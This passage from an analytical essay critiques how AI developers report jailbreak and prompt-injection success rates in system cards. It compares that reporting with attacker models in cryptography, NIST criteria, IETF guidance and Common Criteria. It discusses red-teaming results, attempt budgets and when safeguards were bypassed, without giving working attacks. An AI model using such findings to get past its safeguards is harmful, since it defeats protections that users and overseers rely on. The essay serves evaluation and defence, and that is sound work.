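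"Worst case" here means the worst of the attacks that OpenAI ran, and a skilled person could devise a far worse one. OpenAI says it derived the attackers from its internal red-teaming exercises, but it doesn't state a turn limit, identify the grader or explain what the attackers knew about Astra's training. By the definitions of He and colleagues, the test is clearly iterative-adaptive. Whether it was also defense-adaptive depends on what the attackers knew.

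### Why 99.79% and 8.5% can both be true

OpenAI also gives two very different figures for prompt injection. In its internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23%, so 0.21% succeeded. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 8.5% of attacks succeeded.

The first figure is an average per query, while the second is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works. The extra attempts can explain only part of the difference, because 15 attempts multiply the chance of success by at most 15, and 15 × 0.21% is 3.15%. To reach 8.5%, the average attempt in Gray Swan's test must have succeeded at least 0.57% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as a query in OpenAI's.

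A likely reason is that Gray Swan's attacks were harder. People wrote them, whereas OpenAI's internal test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker of the kind Astra practiced against when OpenAI trained it to resist injections. Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled, so safeguards can't be the explanation unless they helped the attacker.

The choice of figure also changes how much OpenAI's new training appears to have helped. The internal failure rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%, while the attacker's success rate on Gray Swan's benchmark fell by a factor of about three, from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5%. To its credit, OpenAI published both figures.

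Disclosure makes one comparison between companies possible. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, and OpenAI tested Astra on 1,810. Both sets come from the first two quarters of 2026, and both companies allowed 15 attempts, so the tests were probably almost the same. The attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for Astra, which is reasonable evidence that Fable is more resistant to these attacks. It is weaker evidence about attacks in general, because Anthropic reports only 37 scenarios. If OpenAI's test also had 37, drawn at random, the standard error on Astra's 8.5% could be as large as 4.6 percentage points.

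The average also hides that Fable is weakest when operating a graphical interface. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time there, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. In 23% of the runs, and roughly half of the coding runs, a classifier passed the request to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that this did not reduce resistance, because attackers broke 1 of 1,653 rerouted runs and 4 of 5,471 direct ones. Those rates are almost equal, but one success in 1,653 is compatible with a true rate of 0.29%, about four times the rate for direct runs. The rerouted runs were also mostly coding tasks, where attacks seldom worked anyway.

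### From the card to the headline

Even within a card, the summary can omit the conditions behind a result. In the summary at the front of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak", and it wrote the same of Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Neither summary mentions how many hours or attempts went into the search, and a failure to find something means little without that. The problem is one of placement, since the Fable card does have a later section on robustness tests.

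OpenAI published the opening summary of the Astra card as a separate web page, which has no robustness figure. Both versions report that Astra got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. The card then refers readers to an explanation of the test's limits, including the possibility that the model knew it was being tested. The web page leaves out that sentence and ends with the favorable result. Another OpenAI post does include a number, a refusal rate of 91.5% on cyber jailbreak tests.

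A launch post can also simplify a mixed result. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic describes the model as "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". In the card published the same day, Anthropic writes that it performed "similarly or better" on every prompt injection test, but adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The post's wording excludes the ties that "similarly" allows, and its safety summary omits the caveat.

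News writers choose which test conditions to include. When The Decoder reported Opus 5's 2.0% on Gray Swan's benchmark, it included the 15 attempts and specified that the browser result applied to Anthropic's own software. But its headline suggested that Opus 5 "may have solved" browser-based prompt injection, based on a test with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Without them, attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios.

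Two outlets reported the same attack success rates for Opus 4.5 after one, ten and a hundred attempts, but described them as results of different tests. VentureBeat attributed them to adaptive attacks in coding environments, run with Gray Swan's Shade tool. The Decoder attributed them to a Gray Swan benchmark and compared them with results for Google's and OpenAI's models. A security team that wanted to know whether the attacker had adapted would have to check Anthropic's card. If Anthropic had described the attacker in one line beside the original figures, both writers could have copied it.

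Journalists can report the conditions behind a figure when developers state them clearly. Anthropic broke down the results for Opus 4.6 by setting, number of attempts and safeguards, and VentureBeat reported all three.

A figure can also go out of date within weeks. Less than six weeks after publishing the 2.0% for Opus 5, Anthropic gave the model's rate as 4.8%. Anthropic had dropped some older models from its report, which let it include nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The new attacks were probably harder, because Opus 5 also had more protection the second time. Anthropic now requires outside testers to leave its blocking classifiers on, which should have lowered the rate if they had any effect. On the same attacks, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%, almost four fifths lower than Opus 5's, but anyone comparing it with the old 2.0% would conclude that the newer model had only halved the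 risk.

### Whether the reports support their claims

More disclosure doesn't guarantee that a developer's conclusion follows from its results. In June 2025, the AI policy writer Zach Stein-Perlman argued that reports on dangerous capabilities from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly did not support the companies' claims of safety. The companies often reported strong performance on biology or hacking tests without explaining why it was not strong enough to be dangerous. He also thought the companies had not drawn out everything their models could do, and that outsiders couldn't tell how much the companies had missed.

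*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* criticizes reports from the same three companies and Meta on related grounds. It argues that a reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, then to the protections and the remaining risk. If a step is missing, the reader gets only "a summary of institutional judgement". The latest OpenAI and Anthropic system cards the essay examines are those for o1 and Claude 4, so it doesn't cover the tests described above.

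The criticism still applies to some recent work. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed Anthropic's November card and complained that its decisions about risk thresholds remained "a function of vibes". In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the next biological threshold, but he wanted to know what number would have changed the decision. An attacker model wouldn't supply that number, because it describes how Anthropic got a result and not how much risk the company would accept.

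STREAM, a reporting standard that Tegan McCaslin, Jide Alaga and colleagues proposed in August 2025, addresses part of the problem. It asks developers to explain what a dangerous-capability test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. The first version covers chemical and biological tests. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and supplied worked examples and a three-page template.

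STREAM covers what a model can do, while a safety figure concerns how well it resists misuse. But weak testing makes a model look safer in both cases, whether testers are trying to draw out its abilities or break through its defenses. The three-page template for capability tests also suggests that a standard form for describing the assumed attacker could be short.

Outsiders have started to compare company reports, but coarse categories can hide large differences. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records the scope and methods of each company's tests. For hacking tests, one entry lists the tools the model could use and the baselines for its performance. A neighboring entry, marked "Yes", cites only "threat modeling exercises and capability-based challenge construction". A reader could roughly repeat the first test but would have little idea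 how to repeat the second. Answers would be easier to compare if scorers asked for the number of attempts or the safeguards in force.

OpenAI's reporting on resistance to attack has improved considerably in less than a year. For GPT-5.2, in December 2025, OpenAI applied jailbreak techniques to a filtered set of harmful requests and tested prompt injection with "known" attacks. By September 2026, it had retired two older injection tests because recent models passed them almost perfectly. It had also added attackers that adapt over several turns, attackers not used in training, scores for different attacker budgets, and a test by an outside firm. OpenAI chose these attackers without being required to, and it could drop them from its next system card.

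## Cryptography: the attacker is part of the definition of security

Cryptographers' definitions of "secure" include an attacker, so the choice of attacker isn't left to whoever publishes a claim. They call a cipher secure against chosen-plaintext attack, for example, rather than 99% secure, and colleagues know from the name what that attacker may do and what counts as success.

### Security as a game

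A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. Cryptographers define its security through an imaginary game between an attacker and a "challenger" who holds the key. The chosen-plaintext game has four steps:

1. The challenger picks a key at random.
2. The attacker sends the challenger any messages they like and gets back the ciphertexts.
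3. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. The challenger secretly tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands over the result, called the challenge.
4. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, then guesses which message the challenge contains.

A blind guess is right half the time, so cryptographers measure how much better the attacker does:

advantage = 2 × |P(correct guess) − ½|

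An attacker's advantage is 0 if they guess by tossing a coin and 1 if they are always right. The cipher is secure in this sense if no attacker with realistic resources has more than a negligible advantage.

This standard is strict because the attacker wrote both messages and has to learn only which one the challenger picked. An attacker who can't do this can't read an unknown message either. A cipher that always encrypts the same message in the same way fails, because the attacker can ask for an encryption of one of the two messages in step 4 and compare it with the challenge.

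Stronger definitions also let the attacker submit ciphertexts and receive their decryptions. The names below combine the attacker's goal (IND, for telling two messages apart) with what the attacker may request.

| Definition | What the attacker can get | When |
|---|---|---|
| IND-CPA (chosen plaintext) | Encryptions of any message | Throughout |
| IND-CCA1 (non-adaptive chosen ciphertext) | The same, plus decryptions of any ciphertext | Decryptions only before the challenge |
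| IND-CCA2 (adaptive chosen ciphertext) | The same, plus decryptions of anything except the challenge itself | Throughout |

IND-CCA1 gives the attacker more access than IND-CPA does. IND-CCA2 also lets the attacker adapt to the target, for instance by altering the challenge slightly and asking for a decryption of the altered version.

The "non-adaptive" attacker can base each decryption request on earlier answers, but can't make any more requests after seeing the challenge. An AI tester in that position could practice on the model itself but would have to stop before learning which tasks would be scored. Anthropic's attacker Shade was in nearly the opposite position in the coding test, because it had the scored scenarios in advance and practiced on other models.

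### A bound with numbers

"Realistic resources" and "negligible" are still vague. A concrete claim replaces them with numbers:

for every attacker who runs for at most time *t* and makes at most *q* queries, advantage ≤ ε

The bound ε usually grows with *t* and *q*, so the same cipher supports many true claims, each about a different attacker.

Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026), in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms*, work through such claims for the ciphers that protect internet traffic. One of these is AES-GCM, which both hides a message and detects tampering. If *q* is the number of messages encrypted with one key and *s* is their total length in 16-byte blocks, then

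advantage ≤ (*s* + *q* + 1)² / 2¹²⁹

Suppose a protocol's designers want to keep the advantage below 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in 1.1 quadrillion, and no message is longer than 128 blocks, which is enough for a typical internet packet. Then *s* is at most 128*q*, and the condition becomes 129*q* + 1 ≤ 2³⁹·⁵. The protocol can encrypt about 6 billion messages before it needs a new key, even if the attacker chooses every message.

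The bound grows with the square of the number of messages, so ten times as many messages raise it a hundredfold, to about one in 11 trillion. That is still tiny, but a designer who advertised 2⁻⁵⁰ without a message limit would be making an unsupported claim.

The attacker's budget also includes trying keys on their own computers. After *o* tries at a *k*-bit key, the chance of success is about *o*/2^*k*. Günther and colleagues estimate that 2⁸⁰ tries could have cost less than $1 million in 2025. Against a 128-bit key, that gives a chance of 2⁻⁴⁸, four times the target in the example. This is still only about one in 280 trillion, so the attack is no practical threat, but the claim of 2⁻⁵⁰ is true only of attackers who make at most 2⁷⁸ tries.

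The number of targets also matters. If an attacker can succeed by breaking any one of a million keys, the general rule is to multiply the bound by a million, which turns one in 1.1 quadrillion into about one in 1.1 billion. Researchers have proved tighter bounds for some ciphers, but Günther and colleagues forbid designers to apply single-key limits where a system uses several keys. AI developers have no such convention for agents that millions of people use.

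The calculation also assumes that AES, the cipher inside AES-GCM, acts as a perfectly random scrambler, and that software never reuses under the same key a nonce, the number that accompanies each message.

### Where cryptographers must state the attacker

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited proposals for encryption and signature methods that could withstand quantum computers. NIST's *Algorithm Specifications and Supporting Documentation* stated that submitters "shall specify a security definition" for each version of their algorithm and estimate its strength. They also had to summarize the known attacks and the resources each would require.

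NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* supplied the definitions. General-purpose encryption had to meet IND-CCA2, but IND-CPA was enough for keys that a system uses once and throws away. A signature scheme had to stop an attacker from forging a signature on any new message, even after seeing signatures on other messages that the attacker had adaptively chosen. NIST welcomed proofs but did not require them.

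NIST also let submitters assume that an attacker would get at most 2⁶⁴ decryptions or signatures. A server that answered a million requests per second would need about 585,000 years to supply that many. In its answers to submitters' questions, NIST explained that the honest party controls this number, since a query succeeds only if that party's system answers it. Developers of AI systems tend to argue about how patient an attacker would be. Under NIST's approach, they would start with how many requests their service would answer before it cut the attacker off, which for some products is far more than 15 or 200.

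NIST defined five categories of attacker computing power by comparison with older standards that cryptographers already understood. A hash function computes a kind of digital fingerprint of its input, and a "collision" is a pair of inputs with the same fingerprint.

| Category | Breaking the scheme must cost at least as much as | NIST's estimate in classical operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finding an AES-128 key | 2¹⁴³ |
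| 2 | Finding a collision in a 256-bit hash | 2¹⁴⁶ |
| 3 | Finding an AES-192 key | 2²⁰⁷ |
| 4 | Finding a collision in a 384-bit hash | 2²¹⁰ |
| 5 | Finding an AES-256 key | 2²⁷² |

NIST first planned to give each level one number for ordinary computers and another for quantum computers. In *NIST request for feedback on measurement of security* (2016), Ray Perlner of NIST wrote that its definition of quantum strength may have caused misunderstandings. A single quantum number would not have shown how much the work of an attack depends on the number of steps the machine can run in sequence. NIST estimated that finding an AES-128 key takes 2¹³⁰ quantum operations if the machine can run 2⁴⁰ steps in sequence, but 2¹⁰⁶ if it can run 2⁶⁴.

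NIST checked whether each submission was "complete and proper", and teams that had left something out had to resubmit by the final deadline. NIST stressed that this check was not a review of technical merit. Checking whether the claims were true took years of public attacks. If an attack contradicted a version's claimed category without casting doubt on the whole design, NIST's policy was to move that version to a lower category.

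The process led to three standards in 2024, FIPS 203, 204 and 205. Soon afterward, Ounsworth (2024) complained in *security category reference* that he always needed at least ten minutes to find the definitions of the security categories, although he knew roughly where to look. The definitions were still in the 2016 call, and he asked NIST to link to it from the standards' web pages. Readers of AI system cards have the same trouble when the test conditions are in an earlier card.

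The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, requires every document in its RFC series to contain a section on security. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) requires authors to state which attacks are out of scope "(and why!)", which ones the protocol resists and which ones it doesn't. Authors must consider at least eavesdropping, replay, the insertion, deletion or modification of messages, and an attacker who sits between the two parties. They should also describe the risk that remains after protections are in place.

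Unless authors explain otherwise, they have to assume an attacker who controls nearly the whole network but has not broken into the computers at either end. This default prevents them from assuming a weak attacker without saying so.

The 2003 guidelines are still in force. Nir and Westerlund (2016) drafted a replacement, but the draft expired. Arkko and Farrell (2020) proposed additions to the attacker model and argued that any changes must be brief, because authors can't spend a great deal of time on their security sections. The IETF's *BCP 72* now combines the 2003 guidelines with one later document, which covers only the temporary identifiers that protocols use.

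The table shows how much force each requirement has.

| Requirement | Who must comply | Who checks | Consequence of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a definition and category (NIST call) | Anyone submitting an algorithm | NIST for completeness; NIST and outside cryptographers for accuracy | Resubmission, a lower category or rejection |
| Describe attacks in and out of scope (RFC guidelines) | Authors of RFCs | About fifty security reviewers, then senior IETF managers | A manager can block the document |
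| Limit messages per key (Günther and colleagues) | Nobody, while it remains a draft | Members of a research group | None |

According to the IETF, the reviewers can't block a document themselves but can persuade the managers to. IETF training slides warn authors that if they ignore the security review, managers will block their document. Schemes such as Common Criteria, not these people, certify finished products.

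Even with a mandatory section and a reviewer, authors can write something useless. The standard for the TLS "heartbeat", a message that keeps a secure connection open, said it raised no new security considerations. A programming error in one implementation later caused Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read data from servers' memory. In an email exchange among IETF reviewers, *Writing Security Considerations* (Dunbar, 2019), Vincent Roca argued that the section should have warned implementers about the risk. Yoav Nir wasn't sure there was a general lesson, because programmers have always mishandled length fields. Linda Dunbar replied that many drafts on routing and operations had similar boilerplate, and suggested a checklist. A checklist seems better for AI too, because it is harder to write "no new risks" in a box meant for the number of attempts.

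### Bleichenbacher's attack

In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher of Bell Labs showed what can happen when real attackers have more access than designers expect. He attacked SSL, the predecessor of TLS, which protects web connections. Under one option in SSL, a browser padded a secret in the format set by the PKCS #1 standard, encrypted it with RSA, and sent it to the server. If the server decrypted a message and found the wrong format, it replied with an error.

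An attacker who had recorded someone's encrypted secret could send the server altered versions of it and see which ones produced an error. Each version that didn't produce one narrowed the range of the secret's possible values, until only one remained. In *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* (Bleichenbacher, 1998), the attack took between 300,000 and 2 million messages against a simulated server. Hal Finney then checked three real SSL servers and found that two of them revealed the information the attack needed.

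Designers had known that RSA was open to chosen-ciphertext attacks, but people often considered the weakness only theoretical because the textbook attacker receives full decryptions, which no sensible server would hand out. Bleichenbacher's attacker needed only one bit per message, indicating whether the format was right. As AQtive Guard's *Chosen ciphertext attacks* points out, that is strictly less than the textbook attacker gets.

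An encryption scheme that met the IND-CCA2 definition would have been safe here, because it has to withstand an attacker who learns much more than this one did. The mistake was to deploy a scheme that didn't meet the definition, on the assumption that nobody would have such access. A developer who tests an AI filter against people who can't see its decisions makes the same assumption, but an error message in the finished product could reveal those decisions.

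Bleichenbacher calls his attack adaptive because each message the attacker sends depends on earlier replies. In IND-CCA2, the word describes an attacker who can keep requesting decryptions after seeing the target ciphertext. Cryptographers use "adaptive" in two senses, much as AI researchers do, but this causes them little trouble because the steps of the security game specify who can ask for what and when.

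The budget the attack required also fell over time. People came to call it the "million message attack", and the number made it sound impractical. *The "Million Message Attack" in 15,000 Messages* (Bardou, Focardi and colleagues, 2013) suggests that this may be why so many security devices still used the old padding, and it cuts the number to 15,000. TLS 1.3 removed this use of RSA, as *Crypto Groundhog Day* (2022) explains, but only twenty years after the original attack. An AI developer who dismisses an attack because it needs 200 attempts should expect that number to fall.

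### Attackers outside the game

Bleichenbacher also described a version of the attack that needs no error message. Some servers check a signature only after the format has passed, so they take longer to reject a correctly formatted message. An attacker who measures response times precisely enough can tell whether the format was correct. Cryptographers call this a side channel. The attacker learns from how the system runs, such as its timing or power use, rather than from its answers.

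In the IND-CCA2 game, the challenger returns only an answer, so a proof about the game doesn't cover an attacker who can also measure how long the answer takes. NIST treated side-channel resistance as a desirable extra and kept it out of its security definitions, so a submission could fully meet IND-CCA2 and still leak its secrets through careless programming.

Something close to this happened to OAEP, the padding that replaced the one Bleichenbacher broke. He had recommended it as safe from his attack. In 2001 Manger, a researcher at Telstra, showed how to recover a message if an implementation leaked certain information during decryption, a leak he thought very likely. The attack took a little over log₂ *n* queries, where *n* is the large number in the RSA key. For a 1,024-bit key that is just over 1,000, compared with about a million for the old padding. OAEP is much safer than the old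 padding against the attacker in the definition, but a leaky implementation could be broken with about a thousandth as many queries.

### The dispute over "provable security"

The mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes think such cases reveal a general problem. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2004), they examined several typical proofs. They found that some agreed with common sense, but they saw convincing reasons to reject the apparent conclusions of others. They concluded that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently produces misleading papers. Their later review, *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, lists side channels and SSL padding under the heading "Inadequate Definitions".

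In *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, Goldreich (2006) called their claims "utterly wrong" and accused them of basic philosophical errors and of misunderstanding a quarter of a century of theoretical research. He opened the essay with his father's remark that a cabin can do without foundations but a lasting building can't, and he saw rigorous analysis as the field's foundation.

The history of AES-GCM gives both sides some support. *Breaking and Repairing GCM Security Proofs*, the 2012 paper from which Günther and colleagues took their bound, showed that a widely used cipher had a flawed security proof. But researchers could find the flaw because the original claim was exact, and once they had repaired the proof, designers could calculate new limits.

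Neither side argued for security claims that leave out the attacker. Koblitz and Menezes could call a definition inadequate only because someone had written it down. Their criticism is a reason to doubt that a system is safe just because it meets its definition of security, but not a reason to stop stating definitions.

### A ceiling and a floor

The cryptographic bound for AES-GCM applies to every attacker within the stated limits, including those who use methods that nobody has invented yet, as long as AES itself is sound. An AI safety figure applies to the attacks that the testers ran. The two put opposite limits on the strongest attacker with a given budget:

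- **Proved bound:** the strongest attacker succeeds at most this often, if the assumptions hold.
- **Measured attack success rate:** the strongest attacker succeeds at least this often, apart from sampling and grading errors.

A low attack success rate is therefore only a lower bound on the danger, which could be much higher. In *DARWIN*, a better attack method raised this bound for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 1.7% to 78.5%. Better red-teamers might also exceed the 2.3% upper bound from Opus 5's browser test, so it is not an upper bound in the cryptographer's sense.

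Nobody knows how to prove a useful upper limit on how often attackers can get past a large language model's refusals. A cryptographer can show that breaking a mode of operation would mean breaking AES, the cipher it uses, but a model's training doesn't rest on a comparable hard problem. The closest equivalent in AI is a system whose fixed rules limit what injected text can do, since testers can check those rules exhaustively.

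The contrast is less sharp for the assumptions that cryptographic proofs rest on. Nobody has proved that AES behaves like a random scrambler. Cryptographers believe it does because capable people have attacked AES in public for decades and failed. This is the same kind of evidence as a red-teaming result, but far stronger, because a new AI model has had only weeks of attacks, often by testers the developer chose.

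NIST's rules for new algorithms are therefore more useful to AI regulators than the proofs are. Submitters had to report the best attacks known and the resources each required, and NIST told them to be especially conservative if those requirements had recently dropped sharply. AI developers could do both today. When someone publishes a better attack, a developer could lower its claim, just as NIST moves an algorithm down a category.

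Cryptography also supports adding the attacker's goal and the winning condition to the three proposed fields. A name like IND-CCA2 includes the goal, and success is decided by comparing the attacker's guess with a coin toss, so there is no grader to make mistakes. Cryptographers state both even though they are this simple. AI developers have more reason to do so, because the name of an AI test doesn't include the attacker's goal and its grader can make mistakes.

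Standard names for attacker models would also help. NIST could compare dozens of submissions because it had fixed the security definitions beforehand and let submitters choose among them. A standards body could likewise define a few attacker models for AI systems, though it would have to revise them far more often than cryptographers have revised IND-CCA2.

A developer can meet the IETF's requirement to state which attacks are out of scope without a proof or agreed names for attacker models. For example, Anthropic could write beside its browser result for Opus 5, "The result of 0 of 129 scenarios applies with auto mode on. Users who turn auto mode off are out of scope because we compared only the unprotected model with its safest configuration."

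## Common Criteria: certificates tied to a stated level of attack

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products such as smart cards, operating systems and network equipment. A vendor states which threats its product counters and how capable an attacker it can withstand, and an independent laboratory then tries to break it using attacks at that level. Unlike cryptographic definitions, which are written for specialists, Common Criteria certificates also reach purchasing managers and journalists. The scheme's history therefore offers some evidence about whether truthfully stating the assumed attacker helps people who may never read the statement.

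The current edition of the Common Criteria is also the international standard ISO/IEC 15408:2022. It is the first major revision since 2017, according to Common Criteria (2022). A companion volume, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (Common Criteria, 2022), contains the instructions for evaluators.

### From security target to certificate

The EU's version of the scheme, EUCC, follows the rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024). A product goes through four steps:

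1. The vendor writes a security target, which identifies the product and lists the threats it faces, the assumptions about its setting, the security objectives and the detailed requirements.
2. An accredited laboratory checks the target and the design documents, tests the security functions and attacks the product.
3. A certification body, often a national agency, reviews the laboratory's work, issues the certificate and writes a public report.
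4. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes the documents.

The vendor of a payment terminal might list as a threat a thief who opens the casing to read the stored keys. The security objective would be for the terminal to erase its keys when anyone opens it. If the vendor also assumed that shop staff are honest, the laboratory would have no reason to test what dishonest staff could do.

Vendors can write a security target from scratch or adopt a protection profile, which sets the threats, assumptions and requirements for a type of product. The EU recommends profiles for products including passport chips, payment terminals and the tachographs that record truck drivers' hours. Two products with the same profile are much easier to compare because their vendors have made at least the same basic claims.

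Mariia Bakhtina, a researcher at Masaryk University, explained in an interview that a certified product "meets the criteria the vendor claimed, within the scope that was defined" (Zorz, 2026, *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*). Buyers often take the certificate to mean that the product is secure in general.

### Scoring an attack

The vendor also chooses how hard the laboratory should try to break the product. This choice appears on the certificate as a vulnerability analysis (VAN) level, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

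| Level | Attacker the product must resist | How evaluators look for weaknesses | A successful attack fails the product if it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Basic | Search of public sources | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | The same, plus their own informal analysis | 9 or less |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | Closer study of suspicious areas, including academic research on attacks | 13 or less |
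| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | Planned analysis of all the design evidence | 19 or less |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | The same | 24 or less |

The score in the last column is the attack potential, a measure of the effort an attack needs. Evaluators calculate it by adding up points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from finding the weakness to exploiting it | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, one month 4, two months 7, three 10, four 13, five 15, six 17, longer 19 |
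| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, less than a day 1, less than a month 4, a month or more 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, custom-made 7, several kinds of custom-made 9 |

The window of opportunity also depends on how many samples of the product the attacker needs. If the attacker can't get enough access, the evaluators treat the attack as impossible in that setting.

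If a vendor claims AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, and an attack rated at 21 points succeeds, the product fails, although it could still have passed at AVA_VAN.4. Attacks rated at 25 points or more don't count against any product. An attack that takes an expert more than six months already scores 25 points for time and expertise, so even AVA_VAN.5 doesn't cover it.

The methodology works through one attack, in which someone guesses another user's PIN at an office terminal. PINs have four to six digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 3456. The evaluator assumes the worst case, a four-digit PIN, which leaves

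10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possibilities.

The terminal locks for an hour after six failures, but it resets the count after five minutes. An attacker can therefore make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. Finding the right PIN takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours.

| Factor | In this attack | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 42 hours | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 |
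| Knowledge of the product | None needed | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Nobody controls access to the terminals | 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **1** |

The attack scores 1 point, so it requires only Basic attack potential, and a product that allowed it would fail at every level. If the attacker were ten times slower, the attack would take about 17 days but score only three more points for time.

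Common Criteria's own text also gives a total of 1 point, which doesn't quite match its tables. It describes the access as "easy", which is worth 1 point and would make the total 2. Strictly, "easy" means less than a day, so 42 hours of access would be worth 4 points, for a total of 5. The text then places the attack below Basic, although the rating table counts everything from 0 to 9 as Basic. These discrepancies don't change the verdict here, but a difference of a few points would matter for an attack near a boundary.

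The scores are estimates. The methodology warns that the point values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Evaluators may also estimate how long an attack would take without carrying it out in full.

Evaluators don't have to test weaknesses that appear to require a stronger attacker than the claimed level assumes, as the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) notes. A product can therefore have a valid certificate despite a known weakness, as long as exploiting the weakness takes more effort than the claimed level covers.

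### Compared with adaptivity, turns and access

Common Criteria covers most of the same ground as the three fields proposed for AI safety figures, but it divides it differently.

| Proposed AI field | Nearest equivalent in Common Criteria |
|---|---|
| Adaptivity | None, because evaluators must consider every method of attack |
| Turns and attempts | Elapsed time and window of opportunity |
| Access level | Window of opportunity, knowledge of the product and equipment |
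| No field | Expertise |

The scheme is stricter about adaptive attacks than a disclosure rule. Evaluators may not restrict the attack method or how the attacker interacts with the product. A vendor can assume an attacker with little time or skill, but must allow that attacker to adapt to the product's responses. A laboratory that ran only a fixed list of old attacks wouldn't have followed the methodology.

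Common Criteria sets no standard number of attempts, but it addresses the objection that a real system would stop a persistent attacker. In the PIN example, the lockout rule determines how many guesses fit into an hour. The evaluator should independently confirm any claim a vendor makes about such a limit. An AI developer that justifies a small budget by pointing to account suspensions could face the same check.

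A bigger difference is that Common Criteria doesn't use success rates. A product fails if there is one practical attack at or below the claimed level, whereas AI developers report how often attacks succeed and usually release the model anyway. The PIN calculation suggests a way to convert a success rate into Common Criteria points. At one attempt a minute, Shade's 0.56% success rate in the coding test of Claude Opus 5 would mean roughly three hours of work per success, which would score 0 points for elapsed time. But that is an average, and an attacker targeting one of the scenarios that Shade never broke might need far longer.

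The five factors are also a good way to check whether a developer has fully described its attacker. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours attacking Opus 5's cyber safeguards and completed one task. The table scores that attack under two sets of assumptions about the details these facts leave out.

| Factor | Easiest plausible attack | Hardest plausible attack |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Several people finish within a week: 1 | One person works full time for two and a half weeks: 4 |
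| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Confidential briefing: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | No risk of losing access: 0 | Needs weeks of access that the developer could cut off: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | **7 (Basic)** | **17 (Moderate)** |

The product would fail at every level if the attack scored 7 points, but it could still pass at AVA_VAN.3 if the attack scored 17. A reader who knows only the "100 hours" figure can't tell which score is closer to the truth.

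Regulators couldn't apply the existing table to AI unchanged, though. Many jailbreaks take so little effort that they would all fall in the lowest band. The public jailbreak that broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 15 minutes through an ordinary user's message, so it would score at most 3 points if the attacker was proficient and 0 if a layman could have done it. A useful scale for AI would need finer steps at the bottom, probably in hours and dollars. Smart card evaluators already have a separate scale, in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025).

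### Windows 2000 and the "non-hostile" users

In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had received a Common Criteria certificate at evaluation assurance level (EAL) 4. The levels run from 1 to 7 and describe how thoroughly the evaluators checked a product against its requirements, so a product can have a high EAL even if its requirements are weak. Miller (2002), in *Re: Windows 2000 declared secure*, quoted the headline of the press release, in which Microsoft boasted of the "Highest Level of Security Evaluation for the Broadest Set of Real-World Scenarios".

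The requirements came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile. Shapiro's *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* quotes the profile's description of its setting, "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. The profile also states that it wasn't intended for settings that face determined attempts by "hostile and well funded attackers".

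Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, translated this as advice not to connect the computer to the internet, use email on it or install software from anyone the owner didn't fully trust. He argued that an EAL without its profile tells a buyer "absolutely nothing useful". He also thought little of EAL4 itself, comparing it to an audit in which the accountant checks that the paperwork exists but doesn't check the numbers. In fairness to Microsoft, he noted that this profile was the most complete then standardized for operating systems, and that the requirements for commercial versions of Unix and Linux were no better.

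Microsoft's headline was misleading even though the profile truthfully and publicly stated the attacker it assumed. Few readers would have guessed from "real-world scenarios" that the profile assumed non-hostile users. The headline may still have been defensible if it meant that no operating system had completed a broader evaluation.

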